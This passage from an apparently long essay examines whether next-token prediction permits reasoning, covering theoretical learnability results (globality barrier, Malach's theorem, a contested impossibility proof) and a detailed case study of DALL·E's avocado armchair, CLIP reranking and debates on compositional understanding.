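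One of his negative results raises doubts about whether the task tests planning at all. He had the models list the first and last node of every arm before answering. They learned to identify both sets of nodes, and even to sort them, but usually not to match the first node of an arm with its last. Only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. Matching them requires following a chain of links without writing it down, which appears to be the difficult part, but it doesn't require choosing between arms.

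All the fixes stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and the largest maps Frydenlund tried had five arms of 15 nodes. Under conditions closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, with a fixed set of training maps, asking for routes to any node worked in only 3 of 20 runs. Frydenlund reports that Saparov and others had the same problem with scale on more varied graphs, and that having the model write out its search didn't solve it. He can't yet explain why practice on smaller versions is necessary.

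So teacher forcing can teach this kind of search, at least on small maps, if the training data contain the right mixture of problems. Frydenlund expects the flaw to affect complex tasks much less, since such minor changes remove it. That is plausible because ordinary text contains both short and long chains of inference. Bachmann and Nagarajan, however, had conjectured that a model trained on novels would invent conflicts at random and force a resolution afterwards, because it never learned to plan the backstory first. Neither paper tests its prediction on real text.

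### One loop or two

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for predicting, before training, which tasks will be hard to learn when partial progress is invisible to the learner. It focuses on chains of inference, such as getting from "a implies b" and "b implies c" to "a implies c". In one test, a transformer had to decide whether one point led to another, given 24 points with 24 such links drawn at random among them. It reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but it seemed to rely on how many links the two points had, since well-connected points are more likely to be connected to each other.

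They therefore designed a puzzle without such clues. The input lists the links of a graph with 2n points, which form either one loop of 2n points or two separate loops of n. It also names two points, which are opposite each other if there is one loop and on different loops if there are two. The model has to decide whether a path connects them. Counting each point's links doesn't help because every point has the same number. More generally, any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so doing better than guessing requires looking at n or more links at once.

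The "globality degree" of a task is the smallest number k for which some k input tokens, along with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, give a usable amount of information about the answer. Formally, for some constant c and input length n,

I(the k tokens, the token counts; the answer) ≥ 1/nᶜ

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the loop puzzle, k is at least n. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if k stays constant as the input grows. They call the negative half of this the globality barrier.

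They prove that half for a variant of the puzzle with one loop or three. A transformer that starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent can't learn it to any useful degree with a polynomial amount of training. The proof relies on technical assumptions, and the general conjecture remains open. In the experiments, the training needed for the original puzzle rose roughly exponentially with n for models of 10, 25 and 85 million weights. The smallest model still failed at n = 7 (14 points) after 100,000 steps with 512 fresh examples each. In theory, a modest increase in depth makes a transformer expressive enough for such problems, so expressivity isn't the obstacle.

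A scratchpad, the older name for written working, breaks the barrier only if its contents are suitable. Abbe and colleagues prove that giving the transformer room to write but training it only on the final answer doesn't help with their variant. To write anything useful, the transformer would first have to solve the problem that the writing was supposed to make easier. This result applies to networks that start from random weights, so it doesn't directly cover rewarding correct answers from a model already trained on a great deal of worked text.

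Showing the steps during training makes the puzzle easy. Suppose the loops are a→x→q→a and n→y→t→n, and the question is whether a and t are in the same loop. The written steps are "a, x, q, a", which return to the start without reaching t, so the answer is no. With these steps, each token depends on very few others, and transformers learned the puzzle without difficulty even as it grew. Written steps help with parity for the same reason. If the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new value depends only on the previous value and one more bit.

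But the steps alone didn't teach the models to continue for longer than they had in training. On graphs of 24 points, models that had always traced 6 links failed when they needed to trace 12. Abbe and colleagues therefore introduced the "inductive scratchpad". When the model writes each new step, a mask hides all the working except the latest step, and the positions are renumbered as if that step were the first. The model does the same job every time, so it can't learn to rely on the number of steps so far. The cups puzzle, worked row by row, suits this method.

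With inductive scratchpads, models trained to trace 6 links could trace 12. Models trained on parity for up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, and models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers. Another format extended addition from 4 digits to 26, though it made the input less natural. These gains are evidence against the idea that autoregression prevents a model from learning a step it can repeat on longer problems, but they depended on people who already knew what that step was.

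### A universal learner and its teacher

Malach proves the most general positive result. He considers predictors far weaker than a transformer, which compute a weighted sum of the earlier tokens for each possible next token and choose the one with the highest total. On its own, such a linear predictor can't even compute "exactly one of x and y is true". Written steps make this possible:

1. Write 1 if x + y is at least 1, and otherwise 0.
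2. Write 1 if x + y is at least 2, and otherwise 0.
3. Subtract the second result from the first. Write 1 if the difference is at least 1, and otherwise 0.

Each line compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which a linear predictor can do. A threshold gate performs the same operation, so a linear predictor that writes T tokens can imitate a circuit of T such gates. These circuits can imitate any computer program with only a polynomial increase in size.

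Teacher forcing turns this theorem about expressivity into one about learning. Because the training text contains every intermediate value, learning the program splits into T separate problems, each of which is to learn one linear rule. Known algorithms solve such problems efficiently. If the learner gets each rule wrong on at most a fraction ε/T of examples, the whole chain goes wrong on at most a fraction ε. Malach concludes that for any efficiently computable function, there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate it. Learning from questions and final answers alone has no such guarantee, because some efficiently computable functions can't be learned that way.

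The result requires intermediate tokens, and Malach calls the number required "length complexity". One example is parity over an unknown subset of n bits. Gradient-based methods trained only on final answers need exponentially many steps in n to learn it. A linear predictor can learn it efficiently when given a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n. In another construction, letting each step combine up to k bits makes the working about k times shorter, but the difficulty of learning grows exponentially with k.

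This doesn't contradict the failure on star-shaped maps, where, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, their models had to name the first node before writing any working. For Malach's theorem to apply, the training text would have to give the backward route first. In Abbe and colleagues' terms, his data contain a scratchpad in which every step is easy to learn.

The theorem states that a suitable dataset exists, and the proof produces one by running the program that the model is supposed to learn. This works for long multiplication, whose steps people can already write out, but the theorem doesn't provide the steps for a task that nobody knows how to break down. Malach acknowledges that such data may be expensive or impossible to get. His guarantee also covers only new problems that resemble those in training and take the same amount of working, not longer ones.

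### A claimed proof that learning must fail

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that no feasible method can learn human-like cognition from data. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. She must find a program of limited length that responds to situations as people do, but only slightly more often than chance. The paper argues that even this task is NP-hard, so success is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. If the proof worked, it would apply to every model that learns from data, whether or not it produces tokens in order.

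The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which complexity theorists already regard as intractable. The solver gets examples that each pair an input with a label of 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always found a better-than-chance program when there was one. She could run it on the examples, test the resulting program on new ones, and conclude that the labels were predictable if and only if the program beat chance. Her method would solve an intractable problem, so it can't exist.

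*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in this argument. The argument works only if Dr. Ingenia's method has to succeed on any data that a computer can efficiently generate. But her task was to learn from human behaviour, which is one highly structured source. A record of human chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. A method could work well on such data and fail on the artificial examples of Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does establish that no fast method learns everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

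The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring one logic problem intractable because logic problems in general are. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty, since Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. But she must also learn from arbitrary data, which may make her task harder than the real one.

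The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-like AI is inevitable. A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for learning methods whose built-in biases happen to suit the data, as happens when image-recognition networks learn from photographs.

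Another possible repair is to look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and the output of some algorithms, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, is practically impossible to predict from examples of inputs and outputs. But people have small working memories, so they do such calculations on paper. Guerzhoy notes that the learning problem may become easier if the data include what they wrote down. If the algorithm is known and its computer code is also in the data, the problem very likely becomes tractable.

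## How DALL·E drew an avocado armchair

Next-token training works on anything that a program can turn into a sequence of tokens, including pictures. On 5 January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL·E, a transformer trained this way on captioned images from the internet. The announcement, *DALL·E* (OpenAI, 2021), describes it as a 12-billion-weight version of the language model GPT-3. In February, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) gave the technical details.

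### A picture in 1,024 tokens

A 256 by 256 pixel colour picture consists of 196,608 numbers, far too many for a transformer to handle as separate tokens. Neighbouring pixels also usually have almost the same colour, so a network predicting them would use much of its capacity on fine texture instead of the shapes that make an object recognisable.

Ramesh and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, a discrete variational autoencoder, to compress the pictures first. Its encoder divides a picture into a grid of 32 by 32 squares and gives each square a score for every code in a vocabulary of 8,192. The highest-scoring code becomes the token for that square. A decoder turns the grid of codes back into a picture, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the result is close to the original. Picking one code is an all-or-nothing choice, which training by small adjustments can't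 improve. So the encoder at first passed on a weighted blend of codes, which the researchers sharpened over 150,000 updates until it was almost a single code.

Each token stands for an area of about eight by eight pixels. Choosing one code out of 8,192 takes 13 bits, so the picture's 1,024 tokens take 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes. The main objects usually survive this compression, but the texture of a cat's fur, the lettering on a shopfront and thin lines often get lost.

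The transformer itself has 64 layers. It reads up to 256 tokens of caption, which byte pair encoding produces from a vocabulary of 16,384, followed by the 1,024 tokens of the picture. Training covered 250 million pairs of captions and images, and the model went through them a little less than twice. The method was teacher forcing, with the picture counting for much more than the caption:

loss = 1/8 · (average loss per text token) + 7/8 · (average loss per image token)

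The loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct token. Each picture's only description was its caption, and nobody labelled the objects in it or marked where they were.

### From the caption to the chair

Suppose a user asks for "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". A program splits the caption into perhaps ten tokens and fills the rest of the 256 places with padding tokens. The network then produces a probability for each of the 8,192 codes that could go in the top-left square of the grid. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, then repeats the process for the next square to the right, moving down a row after every 32 squares. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI-generated art, summarizes the process as predicting the image tokens and decoding them into an image. Predicting the tokens takes 1,024 passes,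 and decoding them takes one.

Every image token can attend to the whole caption in every layer, but to save computation, it can attend to only some of the earlier image tokens. In most layers, these are the tokens just before it, back to the one directly above. In every fourth layer, they are the tokens above it in its own column, and in the last layer, they are the ones in a small neighbourhood around it. A step along the row and a step down the column together connect any earlier token to the current one, so a few layers are enough to carry information across the picture. For example, when the network reaches the right-hand edge of the chair's back, it can take into account where the left-hand edge was.

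The program never goes back to change a square. DALL·E has no separate place for intermediate work, because every image token it produces becomes part of the picture. It has to combine the avocado with the chair inside its 64 layers or through the squares it draws. DALL·E is therefore closer to a model that answers at once than to one that writes a chain of thought, even though it runs over a thousand times per picture.

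### What came out

OpenAI's researchers observed in *DALL·E* that, when drawing avocado armchairs, the model seemed to use the shape of a halved avocado for the back and the pit for the cushion. They also asked for animals made of objects, such as a snail made of harp, and for vegetables that behave like people. For a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog, DALL·E drew a white radish with legs, a skirt and a lead. When asked to show the radish blowing its nose, sipping a latte or riding a unicycle, DALL·E often put the handkerchief, hands and feet in plausible places. Ramesh and colleagues also describe a tapir made of accordion. Some versions had an accordion for a body, and in others the keyboard or bass took the shape of the tapir's trunk or legs.

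When asked to combine a snail with a faucet, DALL·E sometimes drew them as two separate items instead of blending them. OpenAI found that the armchair prompts could fail in the same way.

DALL·E could also complete a partial picture. In one test, researchers gave it the top 15 rows of the grid from a photo of a cat, with the caption "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch on the bottom". It filled in the other 17 rows and could produce a sketch of a similar-looking cat. With other captions, they asked for the cat on a postage stamp, with sunglasses, or reflected upside down. It was less reliable at changing only the cat's colour. The researchers had not expected this ability and had done nothing in training to encourage it. DALL·E must have learned it from the captioned images, though perhaps from fairly ordinary ones, since many pictures on the internet show one thing in two versions.

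Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL·E more systematically with DF-GAN, an earlier kind of image generator, using 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs on which DF-GAN had been trained. Five people judged each pair of pictures. The majority chose DALL·E's picture as the better match for the caption 93% of the time, and as the more realistic one 90% of the time. About a fifth of the photographs in the test collection had been in DALL·E's training data, without their MS-COCO captions, but leaving them out didn't noticeably change its scores on automatic measures of image quality. DALL·E scored far worse than the best earlier system on a collection of bird photographs, which suggests that it handled specialised subjects less well.

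### One picture in sixteen

For each caption in the announcement, DALL·E produced 512 images and a second model, CLIP, selected the 32 that were shown, so readers didn't see typical output. OpenAI states that nobody chose the images by hand, except for the thumbnails and standalone images.

CLIP, which OpenAI announced on the same day, scores how well an image and a text match and doesn't generate anything. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the dot product of the two vectors is the score. According to *Tell Me a Picture*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. A diagram in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on CLIP, shows the method as a table with a row for every image in a batch and a column for every text. The true pairs lie on the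 diagonal, and training raises their scores relative to the rest. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the task as finding the one text out of 32,768 that belongs to a given image.

CLIP scores each of DALL·E's 512 candidate pictures against the caption, and a program sorts them by score. OpenAI writes that this ranking can have a "dramatic impact" on quality. Ramesh and colleagues kept the best pictures from samples of different sizes and found that quality rose clearly up to a sample size of 32 and more slowly after that.

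CLIP can't have drawn the armchair by selecting among DALL·E's pictures. Picking one picture in sixteen supplies only about four bits of information, and picking the best of 512 supplies nine, while the finished grid contains 13,312. If DALL·E couldn't draw armchairs, CLIP would have had none to pick. But selection can make a rare success look routine. If 1% of DALL·E's pictures had been good and CLIP had been a perfect judge, the best of 512 would have been good 99% of the time. A perfect judge could also fill a display with 32 good armchairs if only about one in sixteen of the originals was good.

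Even a success rate of one in sixteen is hard to reconcile with a high error rate per token. Suppose that each image token had a 1% chance of ruining the picture beyond repair. By LeCun's formula, about one picture in 30,000 would survive all 1,024 draws, and a sample of 512 would usually contain none. For one in sixteen to survive, the risk has to be below 0.3% per token. Many errors don't ruin a picture. A chair with one square in slightly the wrong shade of green is still recognizable as a chair, and the network can turn an accidental bump into an armrest.

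The selection matters much more for binding, which means attaching each property to the right object. One of OpenAI's captions was "a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt, and green pants". There are 24 ways to give each of the four garments a different one of the four colours. A generator that drew the right clothes but chose among these arrangements at random would get about 21 of 512 pictures right, and a perfect judge could fill two-thirds of the display with them. CLIP was an imperfect judge. In OpenAI's own tests it was barely better than guessing at counting objects, and its answers could depend on the wording of the labels. The displayed pictures alone therefore couldn't show how often DALL·E attached the colours correctly without CLIP's selection.

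### Wrong garments and reworded captions

OpenAI was fairly open about such failures, reporting that DALL·E tended to mix up which colour belonged to which object as the number of objects grew, and that its success rate "decreases sharply". These results came from images already selected using CLIP, so the raw output was probably worse. Ramesh and colleagues report a similar problem with the prompt "an illustration of a baby hedgehog in a christmas sweater walking a dog". In some images both animals wore sweaters, and in others a hedgehog was walking a smaller hedgehog.

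DALL·E's success also depended on how the caption was worded. For scenes with several objects, rewording a successful caption without changing its meaning often produced no correct pictures. For several of the displays, the researchers got more consistent results by repeating the caption, sometimes in different words. A person who had understood the first version would gain nothing from the repetition. DALL·E also had trouble drawing words inside pictures, especially long ones, and sometimes drew navy clothes in lighter blues or near-black.

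### A test of visual reasoning

Most of the announcement was about drawing, but OpenAI also tried DALL·E on Raven's progressive matrices, a visual IQ test popular in the 20th century. Each puzzle shows a pattern with its bottom-right piece missing, and the solver has to work out the rule and supply the piece. DALL·E could attempt this without changes because it could already fill in any rectangle that reaches the bottom-right corner of a picture.

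According to OpenAI, DALL·E often solved the puzzles in sets B and C, which involve continuing simple patterns or basic geometry. It sometimes solved those in set D, which require recognising rearrangements or combining shapes by logical rules. It solved almost none in set E, the hardest. DALL·E generally did worse when the researchers inverted the colours, though a person would find the puzzles about as hard as before.

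This part of the announcement comes closest to testing reasoning, in the sense of solving new problems with several dependent steps, and the results are mixed. Inverting the colours is the kind of irrelevant change that Højer proposes as a test of reasoning, and DALL·E failed it. One possible explanation is that DALL·E had memorised the puzzles, since such a well-known test may well have appeared among its 250 million training images from the internet. Another is that it had seen few white drawings on black and so made more mistakes in reading or drawing the shapes. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations. They also come from single attempts at a picture with no written working, so they don't show what a transformer could do with room for intermediate steps.

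### First reactions

Journalists could see little beyond what OpenAI had chosen to show. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text* (2021) presented DALL·E and CLIP as steps toward systems with elements of general intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a narrower claim in CNN Business' *A radish in a tutu walking a dog?*, calling DALL·E a step toward AI that is well versed in both text and images.

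Outsiders could change DALL·E's prompts only by picking words from drop-down menus. CNN Business couldn't use the model independently, but OpenAI ran several prompts for the news outlet. The pandas eating cotton candy came out well. Many of the pictures of a flamingo playing tennis with a cat looked strange, and only one of the boats had a very clear "happy birthday" on it. Aditya Ramesh, who led the project, told CNN Business that the model was "kind of brittle at some things". He was also surprised that it could blend two unrelated concepts into something that looked usable, such as a chair shaped like an avocado.

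Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told CNN Business that DALL·E understood vegetables and tutus, that "it understands how to put a tutu on a vegetable", and that he would have done it in much the same way. In the BBC's *AI draws dog-walking baby radish in a tutu*, he called the ability to use concepts in new ways an important part of creativity and intelligence.

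But Riedl had also searched the internet for some subjects, including "cartoon daikon" and "burrito animals", and found pictures similar to DALL·E's. To get away from well-covered subjects, he changed one prompt to a shrimp in pajamas flying a kite. The results were fuzzier and more blob-like than the radishes. He suspected that the model did better with concepts common in its training data, and said he was surprised how many cartoon vegetables there must be online. He also pointed out the failed attempts to combine a snail with a harmonica, though he admitted he wouldn't know how to do it either.

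## What merging two concepts shows about understanding

When Riedl said that DALL·E understood tutus, he may have been speaking loosely. But the pictures can also support a serious argument about what next-token training produces. Different people voiced different parts of it:

1. DALL·E is an autoregressive transformer, as OpenAI itself describes it.
2. DALL·E drew objects that were not in its training data. OpenAI describes some of the objects in its captions as "unlikely to exist in the real world".
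3. To blend a chair with an avocado and get something usable, a model has to represent what makes a chair a chair. Ramesh's remark to CNN about usable-looking blends points this way.
4. Representing a concept well enough to use it in a new way is part of understanding it. Riedl's comment to the BBC about creativity and intelligence comes close to this.
5. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't exclude understanding, and the case that such models can't reason is weaker than it seemed.

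A September 2021 blog post, *On Dall-E*, came close to combining these ideas. Its author, rhezab (2021), had expected larger models to keep lacking common-sense concepts, but DALL·E's picture of a radish in a tutu changed that view, because DALL·E is "just a big language model" trained on images and captions. The post suggests that concept learning may need only an existing architecture, a lot of data and a well-chosen task, without symbolic systems. It covers only concepts and generalisation, so extending the argument to reasoning needs separate support.

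The claim about DALL·E's architecture is true, but autoregression doesn't explain the armchair, because diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps, draw avocado chairs too. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) cites such chairs as evidence that diffusion models can combine what they have learned. DALL·E therefore shows at most that generating tokens in order doesn't prevent a model from combining concepts.

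### Was the armchair new?

Riedl had found pictures online that resembled some of DALL·E's, and the BBC took this to suggest that the model had copied some of its images. To find out whether it copied the avocado armchair, someone would have to search the training images, which OpenAI hasn't published, for partial matches as well as exact ones. An egg-shaped chair, a green velvet armchair and an avocado-shaped cushion would each supply part of the design, though none of them is an avocado armchair.

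Ted Underwood, a professor of information sciences and English, gives a better case for novelty in *Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning* (2021). He points to a "surprisingly plausible" DALL·E picture with the caption "a photo of a television from the 1910s". Shops didn't sell television sets until the late 1920s, so there was no such photograph to copy. DALL·E seems to have combined the look of old sets with the look of even older photographs.

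Researchers can remove the doubt by choosing all the training data themselves, as Okawa and colleagues did for small diffusion models. Each picture showed one circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small, so there were eight possible kinds. Instead of a caption, the model got a three-digit code, such as 000 for a large red circle. The training data contained this circle and the three kinds that differ from it in one property. A small blue triangle differs from all four in at least two properties.

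The models learned to draw the small blue triangle. After about four passes through the training data, they got the rough shapes and sizes right, but until about the tenth pass they drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour in the data. Around the twentieth pass, they began to draw blue versions of objects that differed from the training examples in one property. Around the fortieth, they quite suddenly began to draw the triangle correctly.

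Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by multiplication. If each of three properties is right half the time, and they vary independently, the whole object is right only 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, it is right 73% of the time. Their simplified model of training supposes that a network needs n separate skills and has a probability p of acquiring each one at any step. After t steps, the probability that it has all of them is

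(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

For large n, this probability stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. An average of the separate scores would rise smoothly, which the paper calls deceptive. A triangle of the right size but the wrong colour is still the wrong object. By the same calculation, the training time needed to reach a given probability grows only with the logarithm of n.

So a network can learn to draw combinations that were certainly missing from its training data, but the result depended heavily on which examples it was trained on. In one experiment, one value of the code's second digit appeared in the training data only with a triangle. When Okawa and colleagues asked for a circle with that value, the model drew a triangle. Further training on one more kind of object didn't correct this, and training on the missing kinds overwrote what the model had already learned. The number of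 examples also mattered. About ten pictures of a large blue circle were enough for a model to learn to change colours, while the threshold for learning to change shapes was higher.

Okawa and colleagues compare their models to laboratory mice and warn against applying the findings directly to large image generators. The drawings are also simpler than an avocado armchair because their colour, shape and size don't affect one another. A triangle can turn blue without otherwise changing, but making a chair out of an avocado requires deciding which part of the fruit will be the seat.

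### A fruit that already looks like a chair

A halved avocado standing on its wide end happens to resemble a chair, with a rounded, upright shell and a lump at roughly the height of a seat. A model that had learned only to match outlines might therefore produce a convincing avocado chair without representing anything about sitting.

A snail is much harder to match with a harp, a faucet or a harmonica than an avocado is with an armchair, and some of DALL·E's attempts at such pairs failed. Successful blends of awkward pairs are better evidence of understanding than another avocado armchair. One example is the tapir with an accordion keyboard for a trunk, since nothing about an accordion suggests a nose.

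In *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks, asks separately whether image generators make good pictures, whether the pictures fit the words, and whether the systems understand the world behind the pictures. He answers the first question with a clear yes and calls the record on the second mixed. The avocado armchair does well on both, but even a perfect blend would be weak evidence that the model understands what a chair is for. An artist who knew only that things labeled "chair" have a back, a seat and legs could draw the same picture as one who knew that people sit on chairs.

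Some of OpenAI's other tests suggest that DALL·E had learned more than outlines. The researchers asked for the head of a well-known figure from a series of equally spaced angles, and the results formed a smooth animation of the head turning. They also asked for cross-sections, X-ray views and reflections. They point out that a painting of a capybara in a field at sunrise may need a shadow that the caption never mentions, and DALL·E could often fill in such details. These tests concern how things look under different conditions, which is part of what makes a chair a chair, but they don't cover what a chair is used for.

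Felix Hill, then a researcher at DeepMind, notes in *Why composition is DALL-E's strength, not its weakness* that a wine hangover is a hangover caused by wine, while a college town is a town that has a college. The grammar is the same in both phrases, so people must work out how the two words relate from what they know about hangovers and towns. Hill contrasts this with mathematics, where the result of composing two functions is predictable. The caption "an armchair in the shape of an avocado" likewise doesn't mention the pit. DALL·E could have left it out or put it on the back like a button, but made it a cushion. This is modest evidence that the network represented chairs partly in terms of their parts.

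Researchers could get stronger evidence by examining a network's internals. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers did this for CLIP, the model that ranked DALL·E's pictures. They found "multimodal neurons", single units that became active for one subject in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider", which have almost no pixels in common. Yet when the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A person who had both concepts would read the label and still see an apple. CLIP also isn't autoregressive and didn't generate images, so its neurons are at best weak evidence of what DALL·E's transformer contained.

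### Riedl's own test

If DALL·E did represent chairs well, that might count as partial understanding, depending on what else we expect of a system that understands. Riedl (2014) had already proposed a standard in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*. The test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". An older Lovelace test, from 2001, required a machine to produce something that its designer couldn't explain. Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could pass that test, since anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time.

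In the revised test, a human evaluator picks a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. A referee throws out demands that an average person couldn't meet. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is of the right type and meets the constraints, and beauty doesn't count. The first round has one constraint, the second has two, and so on until the machine fails. Its score is

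(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) / m

where m is the number of evaluators and nᵢ is the round in which the machine first fails evaluator i.

The avocado armchair meets two constraints, being an armchair and being shaped like an avocado. The hedgehog in coloured clothes has to meet about nine: one for the animal, four for the garments and four for their colours. DALL·E had trouble with several objects at once, so it would probably have passed the early rounds of the test and failed soon afterwards. The test is also harder than DALL·E's public demonstration, which used drop-down menus, because a sceptical evaluator can invent constraints to defeat the machine.

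*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), which revisits the idea for AI-generated art, treats it as compelling evidence of intelligence if a machine meets the constraints as well as an average person would. Riedl himself set no threshold for declaring a machine intelligent, and he didn't think every kind of creative work requires human-level intelligence. His main example of work that does is fiction, which requires planning, common sense and some grasp of what other people think, much more than a picture of a chair requires.

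### Merging and binding

The hedgehog caption is harder not only because it is longer, but also because it requires binding, where confusing which word goes where ruins the picture. That confusion hardly matters in concept merging, because the two concepts become one object. A model that ignored word order could draw an excellent avocado armchair, but given "a red cube on a blue sphere", it would be just as likely to draw a blue cube on a red sphere.

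Adding the reversed caption would make the armchair a better test. "An avocado in the shape of an armchair" describes a fruit with arms, not furniture. A model that draws the same object for both captions has merged the two concepts without accounting for how the words relate them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn made this kind of flexibility central to their 1988 attack on connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network. Someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity and explain it by supposing that thoughts have parts that can change places, as words do in a sentence. In their view, the neural networks of the time had no such parts.

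McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If neural networks can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a system of structured symbols, they offer no alternative to the theory that the mind is such a system. This is a problem for psychologists who want a rival theory, but it doesn't count against a machine's abilities. A transformer that had learned to implement structured symbols would satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand, even if it gave connectionists no alternative theory of the mind.

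Fodor and Pylyshyn also objected that adding memory to a neural network means adding units, which makes it a different machine. A Turing machine, by contrast, can get more tape without any change to its design. A person often does better with pencil and paper, which suggests that they already had the underlying ability. Their objection applied to networks that computed everything internally, but it does not apply to a transformer that reads back its own output.

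Their point about learning is harder to dismiss. They observe that connectionist networks learn from frequencies, so the link between two items depends on how often the two have occurred together. A person who knows what chasing is can picture a ball chasing a dog the first time they are asked, but a network that has learned mainly from frequencies might keep drawing the dog chasing the ball.

### Dogs, balls and training captions

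Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model whose training data are public. They searched about 1.3 billion captions for combinations of a subject, a verb and an object, such as "dog, chase, ball", and found them in about a tenth of the captions. From these they assembled about 769 combinations, many in both directions, and generated one picture for each. Five people rated how well each picture fitted its prompt. Lovering and Pavlick put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted an average above 0.75 as a success.

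They first looked at relations whose reverse never appeared in the captions. With the frequencies of the individual words held constant, a relation's rating was 0.31 higher for every tenfold increase in its frequency. Among relations that had appeared more than a hundred times, 18 of 26 pictures succeeded. In five of six failed pictures of rare relations, only one of the two things was present. When the model failed on common relations, it usually drew both things but often got the action wrong.

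The model rarely managed relations that were missing from the captions. Lovering and Pavlick had expected it to do even worse when the reverse relation was common, so that many captions with dogs chasing balls would spoil pictures of balls chasing dogs. They found no significant effect of this kind for missing relations, but the usual role of each word did matter. The more often captions mention a ball as the thing acted on, the worse the model does when the ball has to act. When both directions had appeared in the captions, the more common one did interfere with the other.

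Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the model generalises by a "mix-and-match" strategy instead of an abstract system for combining parts. The poor results on missing relations support this conclusion, and a systematic model should depend less on a word's usual role. But an effect of frequency alone isn't enough to distinguish the two mechanisms. The models that Okawa and colleagues trained were also sensitive to frequency during training, yet they eventually drew combinations that weren't in their training data. Stable Diffusion also drew some very rare relations correctly. And since each prompt had only one picture, a failure might have been due to chance.

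Mixing and matching familiar parts may be enough to produce an avocado armchair. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, consider someone who has seen a chicken eat rice but has never seen a peacock do it. Because both birds have beaks, that person needs only to combine how a chicken eats rice with the tail from a picture of a peacock to imagine the new scene.

Kong and colleagues turn this into a theorem about how pictures arise from concepts. They treat a picture as the product of several levels of hidden variables, from "peacock" at the top through "beak" and "tail" to the finished image. A model can generate a new combination of concepts if, for every hidden variable, some combination in the training data covers all the values that its immediate causes can take. Different variables can rely on different training examples. The condition is easier to meet when each variable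 has few causes, because fewer things have to occur together. An avocado armchair would need examples of curved chair backs, round cushions and green skin over a curved surface, but none of these examples has to show an avocado armchair.

They also prove that a learner can recover such hidden variables from captioned images, though only under strong assumptions, and they report better results on tests of composition after building these ideas into a diffusion model. This doesn't show that DALL·E learned such variables. But if people picture the peacock by borrowing from the chicken, then mixing and matching parts is a way of using concepts, and Lovering and Pavlick's finding is less damaging to the argument from the armchair than it looks. The finding is a bigger problem for anyone who expects systematicity, because borrowing parts doesn't determine who is chasing whom.

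### A blend takes few steps

The avocado armchair has much less to do with reasoning. The theorems about a single forward pass concern tasks like the cups, where the chain of dependent steps grows with the input. To design the chair, a system only has to find parts of an avocado and a chair and match them up. That chain is short, so no number of good armchairs could be evidence against the theorems.

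The chain rule already establishes the weaker half of the conclusion, that next-token prediction doesn't exclude understanding, so the armchair isn't needed to support it. DALL·E adds evidence about training. Weights that could draw the armchair might have existed without any training method finding them, but OpenAI's method found them.

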